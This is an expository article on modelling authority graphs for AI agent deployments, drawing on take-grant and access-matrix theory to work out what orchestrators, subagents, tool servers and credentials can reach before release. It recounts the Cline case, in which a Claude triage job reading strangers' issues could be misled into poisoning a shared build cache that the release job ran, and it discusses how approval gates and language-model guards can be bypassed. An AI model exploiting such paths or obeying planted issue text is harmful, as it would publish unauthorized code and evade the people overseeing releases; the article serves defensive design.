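# Authority graphs for AI agent deployments: computing what each agent can reach before release

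## Permission, authority and graph models of access

An authority graph shows which other parties and resources each party in a computer system can direct, change or use. Computer scientists have worked with graphs of this general sort since the 1970s, at first for multi-user operating systems. Deployments of AI agents raise the same problem. A typical question is whether an agent that has no right to publish a software package can still cause it to be published.

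An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through other software, and uses the result to choose the next one. Larger deployments divide the work between an orchestrator, which is an agent that assigns tasks, and subagents, which are agents that receive them. To act on outside systems, agents usually call a tool server, a program that offers operations such as "search the issue tracker" or "merge this change". The tool server often logs in to the outside system with its own credential (a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of who is asking).

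Suppose a coding subagent is allowed to edit the files in a project's source code repository but has no credential for the package registry, the site from which other people download the finished package. Every night a release job, an ordinary script with no language model in it, builds whatever the repository contains and uploads the result with the company's registry credential. If the subagent edits a file in the afternoon, the edit is on the registry by morning, even though the subagent has broken no access rule.

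### Permission and authority

Miller's dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006) distinguishes permission from authority. A permission is an operation that a system's access settings allow a party to perform directly. Authority covers every effect that the party can cause, directly or through other parties and shared resources. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write the file /etc/passwd, which lists the user accounts on a Unix machine. Bob lacks that permission but is allowed to talk to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob requests into the file, Bob has authority to write it. His authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as the arrangement of permissions, because he couldn't affect the file if she ignored him. In the nightly release, the subagent is in Bob's position and the release job is in Alice's.

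Miller writes, "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." An agent deployment has several such frames. The agent software's settings may list "merge a change" among a subagent's operations, while the code-hosting service records only the account that the tool server logs in with, not the subagent. Two administrators reading the two settings pages would write down different permissions for the same subagent, but its authority, meaning what it can bring about, is the same in both frames.

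A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from two sources and applies the wrong one. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes the original case, a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. In Hardy's account, the compiler had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, even though the user did not need any permission for the file. The compiler had no way to specify on whose behalf it was opening each file. A tool server that applies one powerful credential to the requests of many agents can make the same mistake.

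Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a thing and carries the right to use it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that each copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt` the copying program receives two names, so it has to run with the user's right to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` the user's shell opens both files beforehand, and the program needs only those two open files to do its work. (Ordinary Unix systems run `cat` with all of the user's authority anyway.)

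### What an access matrix leaves out

The usual formal record of permissions is the access matrix. It has a row for each active party and a column for each thing a party might act on, and each cell lists the rights that the party in the row holds over the thing in the column. For the nightly release it looks like this:

| | Repository | Package registry |
|---|---|---|
| Coding subagent | read, write | |
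| Release job | read | publish |

The subagent's cell in the matrix's registry column is correctly empty. The subagent's authority to publish comes from what the release job does with the files that job reads, and the matrix cannot represent that behavior.

The matrix also lacks rules for changing its own cells. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) added them in a model that pairs a matrix with a finite list of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, runs a fixed sequence of operations. These operations can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject (an active party) or an object. A typical command lets the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it.

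Comparing the matrix before and after a command runs can mislead, even when the commands are known. In one of their examples, subject s₁ has an "indirect read" right over subject s₂, and s₂ may read a file. The command for indirect reading adds the read right for the file to s₁'s row and immediately deletes it. The matrix ends up unchanged, although s₁ could read the file in between.

### The take-grant model

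A graph makes such chains easier to follow. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, credits the first results on the take-grant model to Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976. The model consists of a graph, which records who holds which rights at a given moment, and a small set of rules for rewriting the graph.

The graph's vertices are subjects, which are active (such as users), and objects, which are passive (such as files). The labels on an arrow from one vertex to another show which rights the first holds over the second. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) uses four labels: read, write, take and grant. In the rules below, x is always a subject and α stands for any right.

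| Rule | What the graph must contain | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Take | x has take over y, and y has α over z | x gains α over z |
| Grant | x has grant over y, and x has α over z | y gains α over z |
| Create | the subject x | a new vertex n appears, and x holds any chosen rights over n |
| Remove | x has rights over y | x loses some or all of those rights |

A derivation with three vertices shows the take rule at work. User Abel has take over user Baker, and Baker has read over File 2:

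```
Abel --take--> Baker --read--> File 2

Abel takes (read over File 2) from Baker:

Abel --read--> File 2
```

In an agent deployment, the take rule would describe an agent that can retrieve a stored credential from another component's configuration, and the grant rule would describe an orchestrator that passes a token to a subagent.

Less obviously, rights can also travel against the direction of a grant arrow. Let subject a have grant over subject c, and let c have grant over b. Nobody has a take right, and a has no right over b. Bishop and Snyder give four steps by which a obtains c's right:

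1. a creates a new object d, with take and grant over it.
2. a grants c the grant right over d.
3. c grants d the grant right over b.
4. a takes the grant right over b from d.

The object d serves as a drop box. Because d is absent from the starting graph, the derivation fails without the create rule. The derivation also needs c's help at the third step. A reviewer who took "a may give things to c" for a one-way relation would miss this derivation.

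### Information that moves without rights

The model described so far covers only the transfer of rights, but information can reach a user who never gains the right to read its source. Bishop and Snyder extended the model to include this case. They call acquisition *de jure* when the user has the right to read the information directly, and *de facto* when the information arrives without that right, usually with somebody's help. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop later argued that questions about how information spreads often matter more than questions of access, because many security policies aim to prevent the release of information and not just the spread of rights.

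In one example, Baker may read a mailbox, and Charlie may write to it and read File 3. If Charlie copies File 3 into the mailbox, Baker can read the copy. Baker still has no right to File 3, depends on Charlie for an accurate copy, and will miss later changes unless Charlie copies the file again.

Four de facto rules summarise such transfers. Each adds an "implicit" read edge from x to z, which records that z's information can reach x but gives x no right to z.

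| Rule | Existing edges | Who must be active | How the information moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | x reads y, z writes y | x and z | z leaves it in y, where x reads it |
| Pass | y reads z, y writes x | y | y carries it from z to x |
| Spy | x reads y, y reads z | x and y | x watches y read it |
| Find | z writes y, y writes x | y and z | z deposits it in y, and y passes it on |

In the mailbox case, the post rule gives Baker an implicit read edge to Charlie, and the spy rule then gives Baker one to File 3. The two families of rules also combine. If Abel has the take right over Baker, Abel can take Baker's read right over the mailbox and read what Charlie writes there, although Charlie believes he is writing to Baker alone.

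Bishop and Snyder proved exactly when a de facto transfer is possible. Under their conditions, two passive objects side by side on a path stop the flow, because nothing active sits between them to carry information. Many answers therefore depend on what is classed as active or passive, and the model has no rule for deciding this. Bishop and Snyder note that a stored program module could count as either, and leave the choice to the modeller. The same choice comes up with a code repository. It is passive as a store of files, but many hosting services start a job whenever a file changes. If the modeller draws the service as one passive box, the graph omits the path to publication.

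A second difficulty is that the de facto rules describe how information reaches a reader, while publishing a package is an effect on the world. Bishop and Snyder also give a version of their rules with read and write exchanged, which determines whether one party can get information into another. This version is more useful for agents, because an agent may treat text that reaches it as an instruction and follow it. Miller started from the distinction between de jure and de facto and applied it to access rights instead of information.

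### What an algorithm can decide

Harrison and colleagues asked whether one can always compute the consequences of a set of access rules. Given a starting matrix, a list of commands and a right, their "safety" question is whether some sequence of commands could enter that right in a cell that did not already contain it. They recommend deleting trusted subjects from the matrix first, because otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe" whenever an owner is free to give a right away. For a deployment, this means deciding at the start which people and components to trust.

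No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system of this kind. The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of access rights. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape, "own" rights link each cell to the next, and the current state is a right that one subject holds over itself. Every command performs one step of the machine. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict for all machines whether that will happen. Harrison and colleagues add that the question is undecidable even for a single fixed system, which can be written down explicitly.

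Some restrictions on commands make safety decidable, though not always practical to decide. If commands cannot create anything, the problem is complete for polynomial space, so deciding it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. If every command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide safety in polynomial time for any given set of commands. But Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are hardly realistic, because creating a file and recording its owner already takes two operations.

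Questions about access are far easier to decide in the take-grant model. Bishop and Snyder show that a program can test whether information from q can reach p, by any mixture of de jure and de facto steps, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Their result holds even when subjects can create new vertices without limit, so creation alone does not make the question intractable. The difference is that Harrison and colleagues allow arbitrary commands, whereas take-grant has a short, fixed list of rules. Miller complains that people often misread the 1976 theorem as a proof that nobody can ever decide safety, when it proves only that there are some access rules for which nobody can.

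The edge rules for an agent deployment therefore determine how hard it is to work out what each agent can reach. The safe choice is a fixed list of nodes and rules that test only for the presence of edges and only add edges. With n nodes and k labels, there are at most k·n·(n−1) labelled edges between distinct nodes, so the additions must stop. For 17 nodes and four labels, the limit is 1,088 additions. Applying the rules in any order gives the same result, because no addition can disable a rule. These properties make it practical to compute the closure, the full set of nodes that the rules have reached by the time they add nothing new.

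The drawback is that such a graph does not account for deletion. Bishop and Snyder could disregard the remove rule when determining what is reachable, since an extra edge never blocks a transfer. In a deployment, the same approach treats a token that expires after an hour as permanent.

Rules may still require several conditions at once, as take and grant both do, but each rule should involve few parties. Harrison and colleagues show that checking even their single-operation systems is NP-complete (no known method is fast in every case) when the commands are part of the input. Their proof uses one command that checks whether k parties are all connected to one another.

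When agents can start further agents, the list of nodes is no longer fixed. A step in the proof for single-operation systems suggests a way to handle this. Harrison and colleagues merge a newly created object into an existing subject and observe that the merged subject still meets every condition the new object met. Similarly, one node could stand for all the subagents that an orchestrator may start. Merging them is safe as long as no rule tests for a missing right or requires two different parties, such as an author and a separate reviewer.

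Take-grant's rules are probably too few for agents, however quickly they can be checked. The Purdue doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* proposed three extensions to the model and used them to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system that had no language models.

### The meaning of an edge

In an authority graph for agents, an edge from x to y means that anyone who directs x can direct, change or use y in a stated way. Directing an agent means determining what it does, and directing a passive thing such as a file means determining its contents. The nightly release has three edges. Anyone who directs the subagent can change the repository, anyone who determines the repository's contents can direct what the release job builds, and anyone who directs that build can put chosen code on the registry.

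The middle edge points in the opposite direction to the corresponding permission. In the access matrix, the release job holds a read right over the repository, so a permission arrow would point from the job to the repository. Influence flows from the repository to the job, and the authority edge points the same way. Copying the permission arrows unchanged into an authority graph would leave no path from the subagent to the registry.

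The words "in a stated way" matter because edges form chains, and a chain holds only if the control gained over y at one edge is the control that the next edge requires. An agent that can read the release job's log can use the job in one sense, but cannot alter what the job uploads. Miller treats restricted access to a thing as full access to a different thing that embodies the restriction. Read-only access to a file, for example, becomes full access to a separate object that only answers queries. The log and the build likewise become two nodes, and a path through one does not imply a path through the other.

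A partial contribution does not count as "enough." If a release needs both the subagent's edit and a person's approval, the graph has no edge from the edit alone to the publication. This case needs a conjunctive rule, which takes effect only when all of its conditions hold.

Three questions about an agent are easy to confuse at this point: what somebody has granted it, what it can reach, and what it will in fact do. The settings answer the question of grants, and Miller calls that check trivial. He also calls it unsafe as a ground for approving a policy, since it overlooks indirect access. What a party can really cause, given how every program along the way behaves, he calls eventual authority (EA), and it is intractable to calculate. So he bounds it from above:

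EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

TA is the bound given by the arrangement of permissions alone, and it is easy to compute. BA is a tighter bound that also accounts for the known behaviour of some of the parties. Miller stated these notions informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions.

If publishing lies outside TA, it also lies outside the agent's real authority, so the "no" is reliable. If it lies inside TA, the answer is "maybe", because TA is an over-approximation, which includes every path that could occur and some that cannot. The "no" is reliable only for paths that the graph represents. Miller and Shapiro justify it by the principle that all access must derive from earlier access, so two unconnected parts of a graph stay unconnected. The argument fails if the graph omits a shared folder, and both works also exclude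 covert channels. Even exact knowledge of EA would not show whether the subagent will ever make the harmful edit, because that depends on its conduct.

Miller objects to bounds like TA mainly because they treat every program as hostile. They ignore programs written to enforce a restriction, and so classify many safe arrangements as unsafe. Bishop and Snyder make a similar concession, calling their own assumption that all subjects cooperate fully prudent but perhaps unrealistic. One refinement they mention, from Snyder's *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, counts the subjects who would have to conspire in a transfer, on the view that more accomplices are harder to enlist. That reasoning suits human users better than agents, since several agents may run on the same model and read the same misleading document.

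For agents, the hostile assumption seems about right. A language model's next action depends on its input, some of which strangers may have written, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will refuse. By contrast, if a release job's script builds only changes signed by a reviewer, an engineer can read the script, confirm the check, and replace the plain edge from the repository with a rule that also requires the signature.

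## Which parts of a deployment become nodes

The definition of an edge also determines which parts of a deployment become nodes. Two parts need separate nodes if somebody could control one without controlling the other. Merging them adds some false paths to the graph but removes no real ones, because the merged node keeps every edge that either part had. Leaving a part out is worse, because it can remove the only path to a harmful effect.

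An attacker could have reached the release job of Cline, an open-source coding agent, through a shared build cache. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a job that the project added on GitHub in December 2025, in which Anthropic's language model Claude sorted incoming issue reports. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while analysing it. The job could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not push code. But it shared a build cache (files that one job saves for later ones) with the nightly release job. An attacker who tricked Claude could therefore plant files in the cache, and the release job would run them with the project's publishing credentials within reach. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on January 1, 2026. On February 17, somebody used an exposed token to publish an unauthorized version of the package. A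 graph of Cline's agents, tools and source code would have had no path from the issue to the release, because the path runs through the cache.

### Agents, runs and identities

An agent definition is the stored description of an agent, including its prompt, model and tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent's definition is a text file. Anthropic explains that if several nested folders define a subagent with the same name, Claude Code uses the definition closest to the working directory. Anyone who can add a file to a closer folder can therefore replace the subagent without touching the original definition, and a graph without definition nodes would not show that control.

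A running instance is one execution of a definition, started by a particular event and given particular input text. The definition has an edge to each of its instances, since whoever edits the definition directs every later run. An instance has an edge back to the definition only if it can write to the definition file. If the modeller merges the two into one node, a stranger who misleads one run appears to control all future runs. The same reasoning applies to what Microsoft calls blueprints, which are templates for classes of agents. Every agent created from a blueprint inherits its settings, and disabling the blueprint shuts them all down.

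Instances of one definition can also differ in what they may do. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that starts them. On GitHub, a job's access depends on the event that triggers it. GitHub (2026) warns that the `pull_request_target` trigger gives a job the repository's own token, its secrets and access to the main cache, even when the job runs in response to an outsider's proposed change. Since June 2026, jobs that outsiders can trigger can only read the default branch's cache, while jobs started by a push, a timer or a manual command can still write to it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). One run of a triage job can therefore have an edge to the cache that another run lacks.

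Before release there are no runs to draw. The modeller needs one node for each kind of run that the settings allow, for example one for timed runs and one for runs that a stranger's comment starts. (Agent-BOM, the audit graph that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose, also separates stored components from runtime states, but it takes the runtime part from live executions.)

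The execution identity is the account under which an action takes place, and outside systems attach their permissions to it. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to give a clear answer when asked whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of both. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, an agent that works alone obtains tokens for its own identity, whereas an agent that a user has called can obtain tokens for that user. Microsoft's *Key concepts* also describes an optional third account, a user account paired with the agent identity, for systems such as mailboxes that require a user. Without identity nodes, the modeller has to attach permissions directly to the agent, so the graph either omits the user's documents or shows the agent reaching them even when no user is present.

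An identity also differs from the credential that proves it. Microsoft explains that an Entra agent identity has no credentials of its own. Its blueprint obtains tokens for it, within the limits that a user or administrator has approved. Whoever controls the blueprint can therefore act as every identity created from it, so the graph needs an edge from the blueprint to each identity.

### Tool servers, bindings and credentials

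The node for a tool server records which operations the server offers and who can change its code. If the modeller leaves out this node and draws an edge straight from the agent to the server's credential, the graph shows the agent as able to do everything the credential permits. A tool binding is one agent's connection to the server, with its own limits and credential.

Some formal models leave out credentials. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its model from agents, tools, users and retrieval databases, together with the messages and calls between them. Because the model has no set for credentials, it can represent two agents calling the same tool but not the tool logging in differently for each agent.

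Suppose that a triage agent T and a coding agent C both run commands through the same shell server. T's commands run on a build machine that can write to the cache W. C's commands run on another machine, which stores a repository token Kr. The modeller can draw this in two ways, with H for the server and HT and HC for the two bindings:

```
One shared node              Separate bindings

T --> H --> W                T --> HT --> W
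C --> H --> Kr               C --> HC --> Kr
```

In the left-hand graph, T reaches C's token and C reaches the cache. Neither path exists in the deployment, and using separate bindings removes both from the graph. But the right-hand graph is correct only if the server keeps the two shells apart. If both ran on one machine under one account, T could read C's token from the disk, and the shared node would be accurate. If someone else might take control of the server's code, the graph also needs a node for the server, with an edge to each binding.

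Configuration files show some of this. According to The Prompt Shelf's *AI Claude Code Subagents Multi-Agent AGENTS.md Reference 2026*, a Claude Code subagent can define a tool server in its own file or refer to an existing one by name. Two subagents that refer to the same name may well use the same credential. If they do, each still gets its own binding node, but both nodes point to that credential.

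A credential node records what the outside system lets the bearer do, which may be more than the credential's name suggests. Khan points out in *Clinejection* that Cline's nightly publishing credentials had the same access as its production credentials. A graph that showed the nightly token as able to publish only nightly versions would have missed that it could also publish a production release.

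### Holding a token and using it

An agent that holds a token can send any request the token permits. It can also copy the token, which then works from other machines until it expires or somebody revokes it. An agent that calls a tool server can request only the operations the server offers, even if the server's token permits many more.

An issue tool might offer only labelling even though its token also allows editing and deleting issues. An agent connected to the tool can add labels. If the agent can also read the token, perhaps because it has a shell on the machine where the tool runs, it can edit and delete issues too. The graph should therefore have one node for the token as the tool uses it and another for the token as the agent could use it directly. This follows Miller's treatment of restricted access as full access to a different thing.

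The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbid a server to pass on the token it received from the agent's side. To call an outside service, the server must use a separate token issued by that service's own authorization system. The agent's token therefore opens only the tool server, and the outside service's token should stay with the server. The way servers obtain that second token is less uniform. peteski22 (2025) complains in a personal blog post, *MCP's Identity Crisis*, that the June 2025 version of MCP had no standard mechanism for it. A modeller probably has to look for these tokens in each server's own configuration.

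At Cline, possession of a token outlasted the triage agent. Rizwan writes that the team removed the vulnerable jobs on February 9, within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure, and began to replace the credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token (npm is the registry that distributes the package), and the exposed one still worked eight days later. The team had checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens, so a modeller who copied credential nodes from that page would have missed the exposed token. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and publishes only through its GitHub jobs. That leaves less to steal, although code that runs inside the release job can presumably still publish while the job lasts.

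### Repositories, caches, memory and instruction files

A repository usually needs one node per branch, or at least one for each set of branches with the same access rules. A coding agent may be allowed to write to a feature branch, while the main branch accepts only approved changes. If one node represents the whole repository, every draft appears to reach the main branch without approval. Leaving the repository out removes the path from an agent's edit to the job that builds it.

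The cache needs its own node because different rules govern it. GitHub's *Dependency caching* states that workflows share caches according to their branch or tag, regardless of which workflow or job is running. A modeller who gave each job a private cache node, or drew no cache at all, would miss this sharing and lose Cline's path. Separate nodes for each branch's cache make sense, but the default branch's cache also needs edges to jobs on other branches. *Dependency caching* explains that a job that finds no match on its own branch then searches the default branch, so the default branch's cache can influence that job.

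A memory store holds what an agent saves for later sessions. Ji and colleagues include a memory module in each agent, which works as long as nothing else can write to it. That condition may not hold for Claude Code's subagents. Mintlify's unofficial reference lists three places where a subagent can keep its memory: a private folder in the user's home directory, a project folder that goes into the shared repository, and a project folder that stays local. If the memory is in the shared repository, anyone who can change the repository can change what the subagent remembers. A graph that includes this memory in the agent's node has no edge for that influence.

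An instruction file is often also stored in a repository, but it needs its own node, separate from the branch, because only some agents load it. In Claude Code, most subagents load the project's CLAUDE.md files when they start, but the built-in Explore and Plan subagents do not. An edge from the file to each agent that loads it shows which agents it affects. Without the node, the graph would not show that editing the file can redirect an agent.

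### Approval gates and other guards

An approval gate holds an action back until somebody approves it. Its node stands for the approval itself, such as a label on a proposed change, and reaching the node means being able to supply that approval. A conjunctive rule connects the approval to the action. If B is a feature branch, L an approval label and M the main branch, the rule is:

{B and L} → M

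If the modeller leaves out the gate, drawing B → M makes every draft appear to reach the main branch, while drawing no edge makes it appear that even approved changes cannot reach it.

Putting the gate in the middle of an ordinary chain would also be wrong. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes control policies among its node types and draws a guarded call as agent → policy → tool. That suits its graph, which records how execution may proceed. In an authority graph, the first arrow would mean that directing the agent is enough to obtain the approval, so a search would pass straight through the gate.

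A gate blocks a party's path only if that party cannot reach the approval node by any route. The system that carries out the action must also enforce the check on every route to that action, and the approval must apply to the exact version that goes ahead. If a branch keeps its approval label after somebody adds new commits, the label is weak evidence that the current version was approved. An instruction in the agent's prompt to ask first does not count as a gate, and Microsoft lists relying on prompts instead of hard authorization boundaries as a common pitfall.

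Even a properly enforced gate may accept approval from software. *Appendix GitHub Actions*, a guide by the consultancy ConSol, describes a GitHub setting that lets automated jobs create and approve proposed changes. When the setting is on, a release job could open a change to the project's changelog, approve it and merge it without human review. Turning it off prevents the job from opening or approving changes with the token GitHub gives it.

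If only people can approve, the modeller must decide whether to trust them. A reviewer who reads each change can count as independent of the agent, so no edge leads from the agent to the approval. The model is more accurate with that edge if the reviewer approves whatever the agent's summary recommends.

Many guards involve no second party, such as a shell that accepts only certain commands or a file tool restricted to one folder. These guards don't need separate nodes. Once an engineer has confirmed that a shell accepts only three commands, the shell's node can have edges only for the effects of those commands. Until then, the graph should keep the edges of an unrestricted shell.

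A check found in the code may not fully protect the operation it appears to guard. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, presents an analysis tool that links a visible check to a sensitive operation by an edge called `may_guard`, which records that the check exists but not whether it is complete or effective. Cui also tested a separate set of 22 security-sensitive behaviours by reproduction, and 20 of them had guards and did not qualify as vulnerabilities under the test conditions. The set is small, but it suggests that a graph without guards would raise many false alarms.

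A guard that is itself a language model or a trained classifier should not count as blocking. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which attackers who adapted to such defences got past both kinds. The guard may still be worth having because it makes an attack less likely, but the attack remains possible, and the edges in an authority graph don't represent likelihood.

### People who can edit the nodes

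People need nodes when they can change any of the parts above. In Entra, Microsoft separates owners, who handle the technical administration of an agent identity or blueprint, from sponsors, who are accountable for its purpose. An owner should have an edge to whatever they administer. A sponsor needs one only for changes that the system lets sponsors make. Owners can also add other owners, since Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* lists existing ownership among the prerequisites for doing so. If the graph omits owners, it won't show what an attacker could do with an owner's stolen account.

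Outsiders who can direct an agent should also be nodes. Cline's triage job accepted issues from every GitHub user, which Rizwan compares to giving all of them shell access. In the graph, this is an edge from "any GitHub user" to the triage agent. A graph that started at the agent would show what the agent can reach but not who can direct it.

### The worked deployment

The small deployment below resembles Cline's in several respects, with an orchestrator, a coding agent and an approval label added. Its release job is an agent, unlike the plain script in the earlier nightly example. It has 17 nodes:

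| Kind | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Agents | O (orchestrator), T (triage), C (coding), R (release) |
| Tool bindings | I (issue tool), HT (T's shell), HC (C's shell), Q (publishing tool) |
| Credentials | Ki (issue tracker), Kr (repository), Kp (package registry) |
| Resources | L (approval label), W (build cache), B (feature branch), M (main branch), F (instruction file), P (package registry) |

It also has 17 rules. Sixteen are plain edges, and one is conjunctive.

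| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| O → T | O gives T its tasks. |
| O → C | O gives C its tasks. |
| T → I | T calls the issue tool. |
| I → Ki | The issue tool logs in to the tracker with Ki. |
| Ki → L | Ki lets the tool put the approval label on a branch. |
| T → HT | T runs commands in its shell. |
| HT → W | Commands in T's shell can save files in the build cache. |
| C → HC | C runs commands in its shell. |
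| HC → Kr | Commands in C's shell can read the repository token. |
| Kr → B | Kr lets its holder write to the feature branch. |
| {B and L} → M | M accepts a branch that carries the label. |
| M → F | F is a file on the main branch. |
| F → R | R loads F when it starts and follows it. |
| W → R | R restores files from W and runs them. |
| R → Q | R calls the publishing tool. |
| Q → Kp | The publishing tool logs in to the registry with Kp. |
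| Kp → P | Kp lets the tool upload a new version of the package. |

The three credential nodes differ in whether an agent can read the credential or only use it through a tool. The issue and publishing tools run on their own machines, so T and R can use Ki and Kp through those tools but cannot read either credential. C's shell can read Kr, so C holds that token. Kr does not permit direct writes to M or changes to labels.

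Several missing edges are also deliberate. C works on a machine with no connection to the build cache. A timer starts R, so O has no edge to R. R is the only agent that loads F, and only trusted people can edit the agent definitions. O starts T's runs with a manual command, so GitHub's 2026 rule lets them write to the cache. If a stranger's comment started T instead, its runs could only read the cache, and the rule HT → W would disappear.

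The graph is smaller than a real deployment's would be. Each agent has one definition and one kind of run, so one node represents both. Each account has one credential, which also represents the execution identity. No agent keeps a memory between sessions. The graph omits the tool servers' code and the deployment's administrators because both are assumed to be trusted, and Harrison and colleagues recommend omitting trusted subjects.

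T reads issue reports written by strangers. It has no connection to the publishing tool and cannot write to either branch of the repository. Can it still publish to P?

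## Edges for invocation, delegation and spawned agents

T has no direct way to publish, so the answer depends partly on what one agent gains by directing another. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asks whether a delegation from agent A to agent B carries A's authority, B's authority or neither. All three occur in practice because people use "delegation" for at least four relations.

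| Relation | What crosses from x to y | What the graph needs |
|---|---|---|
| x invokes an existing agent y | Text, sometimes files | An edge from x to y |
| x delegates a task to y | Text and a set of permitted operations | An edge from x to y, and edges from y to whatever those operations affect |
| x spawns a new agent or process y | A prompt and whatever the software copies, such as tools, sandbox settings or environment variables | An edge from x to y, and edges from y for everything copied |
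| x acts under identity y | Requests that outside systems attribute to y | An edge from x to y, limited to the operations x can request |

An agent that invokes another agent can use that agent's authority. If it also delegates, it gives the invoked agent some of its own authority. When an orchestrator passes a token to a subagent, the graph needs one edge from the orchestrator to the subagent and another from the subagent to the token. In the worked deployment, O → T and O → C are plain invocations. O has no tools or credentials to pass on, but it can cause anything that T and C can cause.

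### What a subagent inherits

The defaults differ between frameworks. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* covers applications that developers build on Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Subagents* covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as of June 2026.

| | Claude Agent SDK | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every tool available to subagents, unless the definition lists fewer | The parent session's tool servers and skills, unless the custom agent's file sets its own |
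| Sandbox and approvals | Built-in subagents follow the parent conversation's permission rules | The parent's sandbox policy and its current approval choices |
| Layers of subagents | 3 | 1 |
| Agents at once | 20 subagents | 6 open threads |

A Claude subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation. The parent passes it only a prompt, although the subagent also loads its own system prompt and usually the project's CLAUDE.md. A fork copies the whole conversation so far, so text that misled the parent may reach the fork even if the parent's prompt to it is harmless. In recent versions, Claude can start forks without any configuration.

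A subagent can gain access to credentials without the developer noticing. An inherited connection to a tool server presumably keeps its existing login. Programs also often store keys in environment variables. When a developer sets variables for the Claude Code process, the Python kit adds them to the application's existing ones, while the TypeScript kit replaces the existing ones. But Anthropic's TypeScript example copies the whole environment back in to keep variables such as `PATH`, which also restores any keys stored there. A subagent with a shell in that process could probably read them.

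A developer can narrow a Claude subagent by listing its tools. Tools left off the list are absent from the subagent's session, so the modeller can remove the edges that depended on them. But a modeller who goes only by the names of the remaining tools can miss edges. One of Anthropic's examples is a test runner with tools for reading files and running shell commands but none for editing. A shell command can write a file, so the test runner still needs a write edge to the files unless a sandbox prevents writing.

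In Codex, a custom agent's file can put it in read-only mode, but the parent's live settings may override this because Codex reapplies them whenever it starts a subagent. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a default sandbox that usually confines the agent to its workspace, with network access off. If somebody starts the parent with `--yolo`, which switches off the sandbox and approval requests, the subagent also runs without them. A modeller who reads only the agent's file would therefore miss edges. The graph needs to include every edge allowed by the broadest settings that operators may choose, unless the organization blocks those settings.

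A subagent's definition can also add tools. In OpenAI's example, a documentation researcher's own file lists a tool server that the project's main configuration does not. The parent has no direct connection to that server but can reach it by directing the subagent. A rule that a child agent always has less access than its parent would be wrong here.

Agents differ in whether they can spawn subagents without being asked. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that Codex started subagents only when a user explicitly asked. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later "proactive" mode in which Codex can start them on its own judgement, still within the parent's sandbox. Claude decides when to spawn subagents, and it can start a built-in general-purpose one even if the developer has defined none. A graph with nodes only for the defined subagents would omit it. Anthropic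 also documents a rule that denies Claude the tool it uses for spawning, which removes these edges.

Subagents can sometimes contact each other as well. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gives any subagent that has the `SendMessage` tool the names of the other agents it can message. The graph then needs edges between subagents, even though an organization chart would connect them only to the orchestrator.

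### Acting under another identity

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, the person who builds an agent, called its maker, can connect a tool using their own credentials. Microsoft says the agent then logs in to the service with the maker's credentials even when somebody else uses the agent, and warns that this can expose data or capabilities to people who should not have them.

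Duffy (2026) describes such a case on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. He had read-only access to ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage IT requests, and wanted the agent to use that access to answer his colleagues' questions. Setting the tool to "maker-provided credentials" let his colleagues get the data through the agent. They could not use his login to change records, because he had no right to change them either.

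Let T be the operations the tool offers (in this calculation only), S(u) the operations that ServiceNow permits the user, and S(m) those it permits the maker. What the user can do through the tool is then at most:

- with the user's credentials, T ∩ S(u)
- with the maker's credentials, T ∩ S(m)

S(u) does not appear in the second line, so removing all of a user's ServiceNow permissions would not change what that user could obtain through the agent.

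The graph needs a separate node for each kind of user's runs. Otherwise a single agent node would have edges to every user's credential, and Alice would appear to reach Bob's records by talking to the agent:

```
User's credentials                 Maker's credentials

Alice --> run for Alice --> KA     Alice --> run for Alice --> KM
Bob   --> run for Bob   --> KB     Bob   --> run for Bob   --> KM
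```

KA, KB and KM are the credentials of Alice, Bob and the maker. In the right-hand graph, both runs actually reach KM, so Bob's run too can use the maker's access if a document misleads it.

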